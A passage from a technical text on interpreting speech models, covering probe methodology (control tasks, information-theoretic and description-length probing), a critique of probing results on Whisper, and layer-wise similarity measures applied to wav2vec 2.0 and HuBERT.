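All information about the sound enters the decoder through these cross-attention blocks. $W_{QK}$ compares vectors from two different spaces, and $W_{OV}$ maps encoder vectors into the decoder's space. The encoder's stream could be rotated, and the matrices that read from and write to it adjusted to match, without changing the decoder's stream. The cosine between an encoder state and a decoder state is therefore meaningless by itself, even though both have the same number of coordinates.

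Qwen2-Audio puts its audio vectors directly into the language model's residual stream as positions in the input sequence, before or between the text tokens. Because attention is causal, the hidden states at the audio positions cannot depend on a question that comes after the recording.

The algebra of sums, ranks and invertible matrices holds for models of any size, but Elhage and colleagues' findings about what heads do come from models with at most two layers and no feed-forward blocks. Their analysis also mostly ignored normalisation and biases. They report that larger text models also form induction heads. They acknowledge that the method doesn't cover most of a normal model's parameters, because these are in feed-forward blocks, where GELU prevents the expansion into linear paths.

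Another difficulty is that speech has no fixed input vocabulary. In text models, Elhage and colleagues could multiply a head's matrices by the token vectors to get tables showing which token attends to which and which continuation the attended token makes more likely. For a recogniser with 29 output symbols, such as the English ones in the PyTorch library, the output side of such a table can still be computed and is quite small. Because there is no list of input tokens for the other side, researchers have to run the model on real speech and describe its hidden states statistically.

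## Probes: what a trained classifier can reveal

The most common statistical way to describe hidden states is to train a probe, a small classifier or regressor that predicts a property of the speech from them. The speech model's weights stay fixed while the probe trains. A probe takes little compute to train and works for almost any property with labels, but it is hard to work out what a high score is evidence for.

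### How to train a probe

Chung, Belinkov and Glass (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, trained two typical probes on models whose hidden states had 512 coordinates. One assigned each frame to one of 42 phones. The other averaged the hidden states of a recording and picked out its speaker from 259 candidates. Both probes were linear. Each class $k$ has a column of weights $w_k$ and a bias $b_k$, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

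$$p_\theta(y \mid h) = \frac{\exp(h\,w_y + b_y)}{\sum_k \exp(h\,w_k + b_k)}$$

Training adjusts the weights and biases, together called $\theta$, to minimise the cross-entropy over $n$ labelled examples:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid h_i)$$

The phone probe has 42 × 512 weights and 42 biases, 21,546 parameters in total. A nonlinear probe, usually a multilayer perceptron, adds one or two hidden layers before the softmax. For a continuous property such as pitch, researchers fit a linear regression and report $R^2$, the share of the variance that the regression explains.

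An analyst trains a separate probe for each layer and compares their scores on held-out data. Splitting the frames at random makes a poor test, because frame 40 may land in the training set and frame 41, which has almost the same sound and context, in the test set. A probe's score can also be inflated if the same speakers appear in both sets, because the probe may have fitted their voices. Repeated words cause a similar problem, since hidden states contain information from neighbouring frames and a voicing probe could rely on patterns specific to the word "bat" to classify its first consonant as voiced. The test set should therefore contain new speakers and, for properties of sounds, new words. Speaker identification is an exception, because a probe can only identify speakers from its training set, so the test set must contain different recordings of the same speakers.

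The layer should also be chosen on a validation set separate from the test set. If it is chosen by test score, the highest of the 32 noisy scores overestimates that layer's true accuracy on average.

### Accuracy and control tasks

If 90% of the test examples belong to one class, a baseline that always guesses that class is 90% accurate without using the hidden states. Some studies therefore report the relative error reduction, which is the share of the baseline's errors that the probe removes. A probe with 95% accuracy reduces the error by 50% in this case, but by 90% when there are two equally common classes.

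A high score can also reflect the probe's own capacity to learn. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this capacity on ELMo, an early text model, with probes for parts of speech such as noun and verb. Their control task gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can predict such tags only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

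| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer improved the real task by only 0.1 points but made the probe far better at memorising. Dropout, the most popular way to limit the complexity of probes at the time, did not reliably help. Smaller hidden layers, less training data and a penalty on large weights worked better, although each helped only at some settings.

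Selectivity also changed the ranking of layers. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer scored 97.2 and its second 96.6, but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer scored higher because probes could identify words more easily in it. A half-point difference between two layers of a speech model could have a similar explanation.

Speech has no fixed list of input words that could be given random labels, but speakers can be used instead. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of text models, used two such controls because its labels were correlated with position in the text. One gave every position a random label, and the other shuffled the true labels within each position. For speech, giving every speaker a random label measures how well a probe can do by recognising voices from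 its training data. Shuffling the true labels within each speaker keeps that speaker's proportion of, say, questions and statements, but breaks the link between each label and its recording. This shuffling is useless for gender or accent, which are normally the same in all of a speaker's recordings, so probes for those need to be tested on new speakers.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) probes a text model with prompts and reports 74.5% on a control task, 19.8 points below its score on the real task. That gap would make prompting the least selective probe in the comparison, but the study's other evidence suggested the opposite. The study therefore questions the assumption behind control tasks that success on random labels must come from the probe alone.

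### From accuracy to bits

Cross-entropy gives a finer measure than accuracy because it also depends on how confident the probe is. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the representation $R$ reduces uncertainty about the label $Y$:

$$I(Y;R) = \mathrm{H}(Y) - \mathrm{H}(Y \mid R)$$

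Here $\mathrm{H}$ is entropy, or average uncertainty, in bits. Nobody can calculate $\mathrm{H}(Y \mid R)$ directly for real hidden states. But the expected cross-entropy of any probe $q$ equals this quantity plus an error that is never negative:

$$\mathrm{H}_q(Y \mid R) = \mathrm{H}(Y \mid R) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\big] \quad\Rightarrow\quad I(Y;R) \ge \mathrm{H}(Y) - \mathrm{H}_q(Y \mid R)$$

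The KL term measures how far the probe's probabilities $q$ are from the true ones, $p$.

Suppose half of the consonants in a test set are voiced, so the voicing label has an entropy of 1 bit. If a probe has a cross-entropy of 0.6 bits on the test set, the hidden states contain at least 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 bits about voicing, apart from sampling error. Most software uses natural logarithms and would print this cross-entropy as 0.416 (in nats). Subtracting that number from 1 would give 0.584, which is too high.

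Probes with the same cross-entropy of 0.6 bits can have quite different accuracies. One such probe is 85.4% sure of every answer and right 85.4% of the time. Another is certain and correct on 40% of the consonants and gives each answer a probability of 50% on the rest, so its accuracy is only 70%. Overconfidence raises the cross-entropy. A probe that is right 85% of the time but always assigns its answer a probability of 99% has a cross-entropy of 1.01 bits, and the lower bound drops below zero. Moving its probabilities closer to 50%, by an amount chosen on validation data, recovers most of the lost information.

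### Why a layer cannot add information

Each layer of a frozen network is a fixed calculation on the output of the layer below. Information theory includes a result called the data-processing inequality, by which no calculation on data can increase what the data contain about something else. For a recording $X$ and the complete matrices of hidden states $H^{(l)}$,

$$I(Y;X) \ge I(Y;H^{(0)}) \ge I(Y;H^{(1)}) \ge \dots \ge I(Y;H^{(L)}).$$

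Pimentel and colleagues assume that a text model never produces the same vector for two different inputs, which is plausible because an exact coincidence would be extraordinarily unlikely. One could then in principle reconstruct the input from the hidden states, so the hidden states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. If the assumption also holds for a speech model, its top layer contains as much information about phones as the sound wave, and so would the top layer of an untrained copy.

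A probe's accuracy can rise from layer to layer even though the encoder cannot add information about the speaker that was missing from the recording. Glazer and colleagues' gender probe scored 55.5% at layer 0 of Whisper's encoder and 94.6% at layer 25. The encoder must have moved or rearranged the information so that a linear probe could detect it in the average over frames. The inequality applies only to the whole sequence, so a single frame or an average can gain information through attention.

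Pimentel and colleagues conclude that someone who wants to estimate mutual information should use the best probe available, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound. They object to control tasks on the grounds that a simple lookup table solves them, and that memorising facts about words is part of knowing a language. As an alternative baseline they propose a control function $c$, which removes some of the information from the representation. The gain is then

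$$\mathcal{G} = I(Y;R) - I(Y;c(R)).$$

In their experiments, $c$ replaced each vector from the text model BERT with one that depended only on the word and not on its sentence. For English parts of speech, which have an entropy of 3.61 bits, the cross-entropy was 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 with fixed word vectors from fastText, so the estimated gain from context was just 0.16 bits. In six of eleven languages the estimate was zero or negative. The true gain cannot be negative, so unequal probe errors must have distorted the estimates. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) points out that the error of such a comparison is small when the two probes fit their data about equally well.

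For speech, one could compare a probe's performance on the hidden states with its performance when each state is replaced by the average vector for its phone. The gain from using the actual states would show what the surrounding sounds and the speaker's voice add.

### Information for a limited reader

If total information cannot distinguish a trained network from an untrained one, the interesting quantity is how easily something can extract it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors:

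$$\mathrm{H}_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[R](Y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = \mathrm{H}_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - \mathrm{H}_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$$

The first formula is the lowest cross-entropy any predictor in the family can reach, and the symbol $\varnothing$ means predicting without the representation. The result is ordinary mutual information if $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, and what a perfectly trained linear probe would recover if $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear classifiers.

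Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with an encrypted message. It contains all the information in the original, but a reader with limited computing power gets almost nothing from it. Decryption creates usable information without adding to the total.

A single neural network layer can make information usable by a linear classifier. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, each independently equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is "yes" if they match. A linear threshold can get three of the four combinations right, but no linear softmax classifier can bring its cross-entropy below 1 bit, the same as guessing. The linear usable information is therefore 0 bits. If the next layer computes $\max(0, a+b) + \max(0, -a-b)$, the result is 2 when the coordinates match and 0 when they differ. A linear classifier can then recover the full bit, although the mutual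 information between the hidden state and the label was already 1 bit before this layer.

In these terms, the voicing probe's cross-entropy of 0.6 bits means that a linear classifier can use at least 0.4 bits of voicing information. This is a lower bound because training may not have found the best linear classifier. If a multilayer perceptron reached 0.3 bits on the same states, a classifier of that kind could use at least 0.7. The amount of usable information depends on the family of classifiers, so a study has to state which family it used. A linear classifier is a sensible default because every attention and feed-forward block begins by multiplying the normalised hidden state by matrices, but it only roughly approximates the rest of the network.

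*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version that suits speech well. It measures the information usable beyond some other variable $W$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y \mid W) = \mathrm{H}_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid W) - \mathrm{H}_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid W, R)$$

To test for emotion, for instance, an analyst can train one probe on average pitch and loudness, and another on those two numbers plus the hidden state. The difference in cross-entropy measures how much information about emotion the hidden state adds to pitch and loudness, which can be measured directly from the sound wave.

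### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction differently, by the smallest number of bits a sender needs to transmit the labels to a receiver. Both have the hidden states, but only the sender has the labels. A probe reduces this number, since a label that it predicts with probability $p$ takes only $-\log_2 p$ bits, but the receiver needs the probe as well.

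In the online code, both sides build the same probe as the labels arrive. The sender transmits a first block of $t_1$ labels from $K$ classes without any prediction, both sides train a probe on it, and the sender uses that probe to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far. With blocks that end at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the total length is

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big).$$

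Suppose 1,000 phones have a balanced two-way label. Encoding the first 100 labels takes 100 bits. If the label follows a simple rule, the next 300 might need 0.3 bits each and the last 600 might need 0.2 each, for a total of 310 bits. If the probe has to memorise many special cases, they might need 0.9 and 0.6 bits each, for a total of 730. A probe trained on all 1,000 phones could reach the same accuracy in both cases, but the code is longer in the second case because the label is much harder to learn.

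The variational code instead pays for the probe's weights directly:

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + n\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta)\big]$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to send the weights, and the second is the number needed to send the $n$ labels, with the cross-entropy $\mathcal{L}$ measured in bits. Sender and receiver agree on a distribution $\alpha$ over weights in advance, and training finds a second distribution, $\beta$. Weights that need little precision take few bits to send. The online code is easier to use because it needs only an ordinary probe and several rounds of training.

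Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with both codes. At ELMo's lowest layer, a large probe scored higher on the random tags than on the real ones, 96.3% against 93.7%. The online code ranked the tasks correctly, since it was shorter for the real tags (173 kilobits) than for the random ones (302 kilobits). Accuracy at this layer was higher on the random tags for eight of ten probe designs, but the code was never shorter for them. The random seed also changed which of the two upper layers had the higher accuracy, while their code lengths remained clearly different.

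### Untrained networks and the choice of pooling

Running the same probes on a copy of the model with random weights shows how much of a score comes from the input and the architecture. When Voita and Titov randomised every ELMo layer above the word vectors, a part-of-speech probe still scored 95.7%, against 97.8% for the trained model. The online code lengths were further apart, at 294 kilobits for the randomised model and 192 for the trained one.

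The best-known comparison for speech is *Analyzing analytical methods* (Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi, 2020), which covers three networks. One was a Transformer speech recogniser with 12 encoder layers. The other two were recurrent networks, which process a recording step by step and retain information from earlier steps. One recurrent network was trained to match spoken captions with images, and the other to transcribe the same captions.

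They looked for phonemes, the speech sounds that distinguish words in a language, with two kinds of probe. A local probe predicted the phoneme at a single frame. A global probe predicted which phonemes occurred in the whole utterance from one vector, which was either a plain average or an average with learned weights. They also used representational similarity analysis, which has no trained classifier and tests whether pairs of recordings with similar phoneme sequences also have similar vectors.

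The local probe showed a clear difference between the trained and untrained Transformer. It showed little difference for the recurrent networks, where phonemes were almost as easy to decode with random weights as after training. The global probe, however, showed a gap between the trained and untrained recurrent networks that opened at the first recurrent layer and widened quickly. Chrupała and colleagues write that if they had used only the local probe, they would have concluded that training only weakly affects how recurrent networks encode phonemes.

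They attribute this to the architecture. A recurrent layer with random weights mixes each frame with the frames just before it, which gives a linear probe useful local context, and deeper layers add more. In an untrained Transformer, attention mixes frames from the whole recording, so deeper layers don't help the probe. Averaging over an utterance removes most of the random recurrent network's advantage, because its activations largely cancel out.

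The choice of pooling method therefore affects the results. The learned weights gave more erratic results than the plain average, probably because they are harder to train. The global task also differs from the local one, since detecting that [b] occurs somewhere in an utterance does not require locating it. For these reasons, Chrupała and colleagues recommend using global methods alongside local probes and including a random-weights baseline in every study.

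They also addressed a confound in the image-matching network. Captions of similar pictures tend to contain similar words, so a layer that represented only the picture's content would appear to encode phonemes. In the similarity analysis, they predicted phoneme similarity from image similarity, then measured how much adding the network's similarities improved the prediction. It improved substantially for the top layers, which suggests that these layers do encode the sounds themselves.

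A comparison with a randomised network depends on which weights are reset. In wav2vec 2.0, resetting the whole network also destroys the learned convolutional filters, so the comparison measures the effect of all the training. Resetting only the Transformer layers isolates their contribution.

### The probes on Whisper

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, list current standards for probing. They include control-task baselines, simple probes, results for every layer, and repeated runs with different seeds and data splits. Glazer and colleagues' probes on Whisper-large-v3 meet only some of these. Their probes are linear and they report scores across layers, but their appendix contains no control tasks and no untrained copy of Whisper. Besides a set of probes for word meaning, they report the following:

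| Property | Hidden states | Training / test recordings | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker gender | encoder, averaged over time | 2,000 / 500 | 94.6% (layer 25) |
| Clean or noisy recording | encoder, averaged over time | LibriSpeech development / test sets | 90.0% (layer 27) |
| Accent (four classes) | encoder, averaged over time | 2,400 / 337 | 97.0% (layer 22) |
| No errors or many errors | decoder, last token | 350 or 400 in total | 93.4% (layer 22) |
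| Speech or non-speech | decoder, last token | 800 in total | 100% (layers 10–28) |

The gender result is the most solid. All the recordings come from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, so the probe could not use differences between corpora to tell men from women. LibriSpeech's training and test portions have different speakers, which rules out memorised voices if the 2,000 training examples come from the training portion. But the test portion has only 40 speakers, with about 12 of the 500 test recordings each, so the 27 errors could come from as few as two or three unusual voices. Comparing the result with a probe trained on average pitch alone would show how much of the score depends on other information from Whisper.

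The 55.5% at layer 0 is strangely low, since men's and women's voices differ in their average spectrum. It may partly reflect how the probe trained on that layer. An untrained encoder would be a better baseline.

Glazer and colleagues interpret the next result as a sign that the encoder separates clean from noisy speech, but the labels, LibriSpeech's "clean" and "other", are a poor measure of noise. LibriSpeech's creators sorted speakers into these groups by the number of errors an earlier recogniser made on their speech. A probe could score well by detecting accents or unclear articulation, which also cause errors. Adding known amounts of noise to the same recordings would be a better test.

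The accent results in the text and the appendix differ sharply. The text gives 97.0% accuracy at layer 22, but the appendix lists 79.0% at layer 20 and 82.5% at layer 25. For South African speakers, accuracy is 74% at layer 20, 96.1% at layer 22 and 68% at layer 25. Such a jump is hard to believe, because the residual stream normally changes gradually from layer to layer. The test sets also seem to differ. Every class score in the appendix is a multiple of 2%, which suggests 50 recordings per class and 200 in total, rather than 337. Until someone resolves this, about 80% is a safer estimate, which is still far above the 25% expected by chance.

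Even that figure may not measure accent alone. If the recordings of one accent come from a few speakers or a single source, the probe can succeed by recognising a voice or a microphone. A convincing test would use new speakers from each region, recorded under the same conditions.

The error-detection probe is trained to distinguish perfect transcripts from very bad ones. Glazer and colleagues say they chose 150 LibriSpeech recordings without errors and the 200 with the highest word error rates. That makes 350, but they describe a dataset of 400 samples, with 30% set aside for testing. The accuracies in the appendix fit neither total. Nearly all of them correspond to whole numbers of correct classifications out of 90 test and 210 training recordings, so the dataset probably had 300 recordings, perhaps 150 of each kind.

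The best score, at layer 22, is 84 correct out of 90 test recordings, with a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 97%. Layer 10 had 81 correct, or 90%, which is within that interval, so the data do not show that layer 22 is better than layer 10. Training accuracy is 100% at most of the listed layers from 15 upwards, but this is uninformative because a linear classifier in 1,280 dimensions can almost always separate 210 points perfectly, even if their labels are random.

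Glazer and colleagues checked that the two groups had the same distribution of text lengths, which rules out length as an easy cue. They also repeated the experiment on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, and reached 88.1% accuracy. Accuracy for Qwen2-Audio was 83.6% on Common Voice but only 70.2% on LibriSpeech.

They describe the probe as a detector of hallucinations, meaning fluent output with no basis in the audio, but a high error rate can have other causes, such as rare names or a difficult speaker. The selection also leaves out ordinary transcripts with a few mistakes, which would be harder to classify. Because the probe reads the decoder's state at the end of the transcript, it can flag a bad transcript only after Whisper has produced it. The natural baseline is the average probability that Whisper assigned to its own words, which requires almost no extra computation.

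The perfect score for speech against non-speech has the most obvious confound. The 400 speech samples came from three speech corpora, and the 400 non-speech samples came from three collections of other sounds or from generated white noise, so the probe could have separated the classes by differences in recording equipment or file compression. The score of 99.17% at layer 31 corresponds to 119 out of 120, so the test set probably had 120 recordings. With no errors on 120 recordings, the true error rate could still be as high as 2.5%.

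The decoder's output is another possible cue. Glazer and colleagues concentrated on non-speech recordings that Whisper had transcribed as coherent words. By the last token, the hidden state contains information about that transcript, and its invented phrases may differ considerably from sentences in an audiobook. Training a classifier on the transcripts alone would show how much of the separation comes from the text. Pauses within speech recordings would provide non-speech examples from the same microphones. If a probe still succeeded on these examples, one could erase the distinction from the hidden states and see whether Whisper's transcripts change.

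## Comparing layers by correlation: where sounds, words and meaning appear

Training a separate probe for every layer, property and model takes time, and the scores depend on the probe's design. Many studies of speech models instead compare a layer's hidden states directly with a reference, such as phone labels or the word vectors of a text model. In Pasad's thesis, *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, one run of the most widely used measure took 1.4 seconds on phone labels, while a linear classifier took 10.9 seconds. Repeating the comparison at every layer gives a layer profile, a curve of the score against depth. Much of what researchers believe about where speech models represent sounds, words and meaning comes from such profiles.

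### Four measures

For $n$ speech segments, such as phones, each row of the $n \times p$ matrix $X$ is the pooled hidden state of one segment. The $n \times q$ matrix $Y$ describes the same segments in another way. For phone labels, $Y$ has one column per phone, and each row has a 1 in the column for that segment's phone and 0 everywhere else. The first two measures below require subtracting the average of each column from $X$ and $Y$ first.

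Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of $X$'s columns and the weighted sum of $Y$'s columns that correlate most strongly:

$$\rho_1 = \max_{a,\,b}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xa,\ Yb)$$

It then finds the next most strongly correlated pair among the sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and continues until it has $d = \min(p, q)$ correlations. The plain CCA score is their average. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) uses a weighted average instead:

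$$\mathrm{PWCCA} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \alpha_i \rho_i, \qquad \alpha_i \propto \sum_j |x_j^\top h_i|, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

Here $x_j$ is a column of $X$ and $h_i$ is the $i$-th weighted sum, scaled to unit length. Sums that account for more of the data get more weight, so chance correlations in minor directions matter less.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) has no weights to fit:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

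Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The formula gives the cosine between two $n \times n$ matrices, one listing the dot products between all pairs of segments in $X$ and the other listing those in $Y$.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) also compares pairs of segments. The analyst computes the distance between every pair of rows of $X$, does the same for $Y$, and correlates the two lists of $n(n-1)/2$ distances. The analyst can choose which distance and which correlation coefficient to use.

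The ABX test comes from research on speech perception. Each trial has three segments, of which A and X belong to the same category and B to a different one. The score is the share of trials in which X is closer to A than to B:

$$\mathrm{ABX} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(A,B,X)} \mathbb{1}\big[\,d(A,X) < d(B,X)\,\big]$$

Guessing gives 0.5.

The measures differ in which changes to the hidden states leave the score the same:

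| Measure | Changes that have no effect |
|---|---|
| CCA | any invertible linear map; adding a constant vector |
| Linear CKA | rotation; multiplying everything by one number; adding a constant vector |
| RSA or ABX with Euclidean distance | the same as for linear CKA |
| RSA or ABX with cosine distance | rotation; rescaling each vector separately |

PWCCA's correlations have the same invariance as those of CCA, but its weights sum absolute values over coordinates, so even a rotation of $X$ can change them. The original implementation takes the weights from whichever matrix has fewer columns. With 39 phone labels, that is the label matrix, so stretching the hidden states does not change the score. Software also adds small constants to the covariance matrices for numerical stability, which makes the invariance approximate.

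The gains in layer normalisation stretch coordinates unequally, so they can change a layer's CKA score but not its CCA score, even if the layer's information about phones stays the same.

### An example of disagreement

Suppose two speakers each say [b] and [p]. The hidden state has one coordinate for the speaker, $s = \pm 1$, and one for voicing, $v = \pm 1$. Three layers scale these two coordinates differently, and the reference $Y$ is voicing alone. RSA here uses Euclidean distances and Pearson correlation.

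| Hidden state | CCA | CKA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(10s,\ v)$ | 1.00 | 0.01 | −0.50 |
| $(s,\ v)$ | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| $(s,\ 10v)$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

CCA scores are flat across the three layers because a weighted sum of the coordinates recovers voicing perfectly in each. CKA and RSA scores rise steeply as voicing accounts for more of the distance between vectors. Both results are correct. A linear probe would also recover voicing equally well from all three layers, while clustering by distance would group the first layer's vectors by speaker.

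ABX results also depend on the choice of trials. In the first layer, let X be speaker 1's [b]. If A is speaker 2's [b] and B is speaker 1's [p], their distances from X are 20 and 2, so ABX wrongly picks B. If A and B both come from speaker 2, the distances are 20 and 20.1, so ABX correctly picks A.

The reason for the disagreement becomes clear if we split $X$ into its principal directions $u_i$ with variances $\lambda_i$, and $Y$ into $v_j$ with variances $\mu_j$:

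$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i^\top v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}$$

The numerator of CKA would equal the sum of the squared canonical correlations if all the variances in it were 1. CKA multiplies each term by the variances, so a coordinate ten times as large counts a hundred times as much.

### Known failures

A few high-variance directions can almost determine a CKA score. In Pasad's thesis, CKA never exceeded 0.4 for phone or word identity or 0.2 for word meaning, which makes it hard to tell whether small differences between layers matter. Measures of the CCA type instead treat directions with high and low variance equally. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) cites earlier findings that this can make trained and untrained networks look alike. It also cites work in which researchers changed CKA scores to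 arbitrary values while barely changing what the network computed.

CCA also needs many more segments than coordinates. If $X$ has at least $n - 1$ independent columns, some weighted sum of them matches any reference exactly, and every correlation is 1. With more data the problem shrinks but doesn't disappear. If $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated noise and $p \ge q$, the expected average of the squared correlations is

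$$\frac{p}{n-1}.$$

The ratio of 1,024 coordinates to 4,800 word segments is 0.21, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.46 between unrelated data. An early speech study used samples of this size for its comparisons with word vectors and calculated the scores on the same data used for fitting. The stabilising constants reduce this inflation, which should be similar at every layer, so the shape of a profile is more trustworthy than its height. Calculating the scores on held-out data corrects the problem, as it does for probes.

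Even with a reliable measure, the score depends on which items are compared, so a study that reports one score for "vowels" should list the vowels it used. Khaous and Wisniewski tested whether models arrange vowels in the same way as their first two formants, the lowest resonances of the vocal tract. Across fifteen languages, the median RSA score was 0.90 for pre-trained models, 0.85 for ordinary spectral features and 0.50 for networks with random weights. In English, the gap between the pre-trained models and the spectral features was 0.05, but it differed by an average of 0.15 between two random sets of five vowels. Merging the 28 English vowel categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest models by 0.12 and those of the six strongest by only 0.03.

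### The rise and fall in wav2vec 2.0

The standard account of layer profiles in speech begins with *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-Supervised Speech Representation Model* by Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021). They compared wav2vec 2.0's hidden states with spectral features and with GloVe vectors, which represent a word's meaning by the words that occur near it in text. For phone and word labels, they clustered the hidden states and estimated the mutual information between clusters and labels. They averaged the hidden states over the middle third of each phone and over the whole of each word.

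| Property | Best layers, Base (of 12) | Best layers, Large trained on Libri-Light (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral features | last convolutions, first layers | last convolutions, first two layers |
| Phone identity | 6–7 | 11 and 18–19 |
| Word identity | similar to phones | 12–18 |
| Word meaning (GloVe) | 7–8 | 14–16 |

They describe this as an order from acoustic to phonetic to word-level content and then to meaning. Spectral features clearly come before the rest, but phones, words and meaning overlap a great deal. In the Base model, their peaks are at most two layers apart.

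After the middle layers, the hidden states become more similar to the output of the convolutions again, and information about words declines. Pasad and colleagues compare this to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The training task may explain this pattern, because the last layer has to identify a unit that the model derived from the convolutions' output. A vector that resembles this output is therefore more useful there than one that identifies the word.

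Fine-tuning supports this explanation. After training on transcripts, the top layers no longer returned towards the input, and word information in layers 19–24 of the Large model increased. The top layers also changed the most, so Pasad and colleagues concluded that these layers are a poor starting point for a recogniser. They tested this by resetting the last one to three layers of the Base model before fine-tuning. With ten minutes of transcribed speech, the word error rate on clean recordings fell from 49.0% to 44.1%. With ten hours, it fell only from 11.3% to 10.9%.

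The last two layers often broke the trend of the layers before them, but this irregularity disappeared when the researchers masked parts of the input and looked only at the masked frames. The training loss covers only masked frames, so nothing forces the final layers to produce sensible vectors for the rest. Any profile of normal, unmasked speech is therefore somewhat unreliable for the last layers.

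The Large model has a dip between its two phone peaks, while a Large model trained on 960 hours has none. Pasad and colleagues attribute this difference to the amount of training data. But the two models also apply layer normalisation at different positions, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

### The objective or its targets?

In *Comparative Layer-wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, which covers eleven models, Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022) examined whether other models follow the same pattern. They switched to PWCCA for all properties and scored it on held-out data. In models that have to recover the output of the convolutions, such as wav2vec 2.0 and its multilingual relative XLSR-53, phone and word information peaked in the middle layers and dropped at the top. In HuBERT and WavLM, which predict cluster labels from a middle layer of an earlier model,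 this information was concentrated in higher layers and dropped less. In a network with random weights, the hidden states hardly changed from layer to layer, so the profiles result from training.

Layers with higher word scores also tended to perform better when Pasad and colleagues trained small recognisers and command classifiers on single layers, with an average rank correlation of 0.90. In three models, the best single layer gave a word error rate 4–9% lower, in relative terms, than a learned mixture of all layers. However, recognisers trained on layers 22 and 24 of wav2vec 2.0 Large failed to learn, even though those layers had a reasonable phone score of 0.6.

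The 2022 study tied the differences between models to the pre-training objective. This agreed with earlier work by Chung and colleagues, who compared nine smaller speech models with CKA and a variant of CCA. Two models with the same objective were always more similar to each other than to models with a different objective, even if one of the two was a Transformer and the other a recurrent network. But wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT differ in both the form of the loss and the targets, and only HuBERT takes its targets from an earlier round of training. Pasad and colleagues already suspected that the targets mattered more.

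Huo and Dunbar (2025), in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, separated the effects of the training objective and iterative refinement. They built a version of HuBERT with wav2vec 2.0's contrastive loss, then trained it and the standard version for two rounds on the same targets, made by HuBERT's usual method. In the first round, both versions resembled wav2vec 2.0, with a word score that peaked at about 0.60 in layers 6 and 7 and then fell almost to its starting level. In the second round, the score peaked at about 0.66 in layer 9 for both versions and fell much less. The choice of loss had no effect comparable to that of the second round.

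Longer training was another possible explanation, since a second-round model builds on the training of the first. Huo and Dunbar trained wav2vec 2.0 for 500,000 updates, as many as two rounds of HuBERT combined, and its profile still matched that of first-round HuBERT. A third round of HuBERT further raised the word score in the final layers. Speaker information in those layers declined with each round after the first.

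So the 2022 grouping of models holds, but the targets explain it better than the form of the loss does. These experiments cover only 12-layer models and three properties, so the loss may still matter for other models or properties.

*Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) used different measures on Dutch and also found that speech Transformers do not always follow the sequence from sound to word to meaning. The researchers trained six models on 831 hours of speech and tracked nine kinds of structure, from acoustics to grammar. In wav2vec 2.0 and first-round HuBERT, acoustic, phone and syllable scores peaked in successively later layers, but word and grammar scores mostly peaked together in layer 7. In second-round HuBERT, the more abstract properties peaked in earlier layers than phones,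 syllables and word forms. The researchers suggest that a unit's length may explain more of the order than its abstractness.

### When each property appears during training

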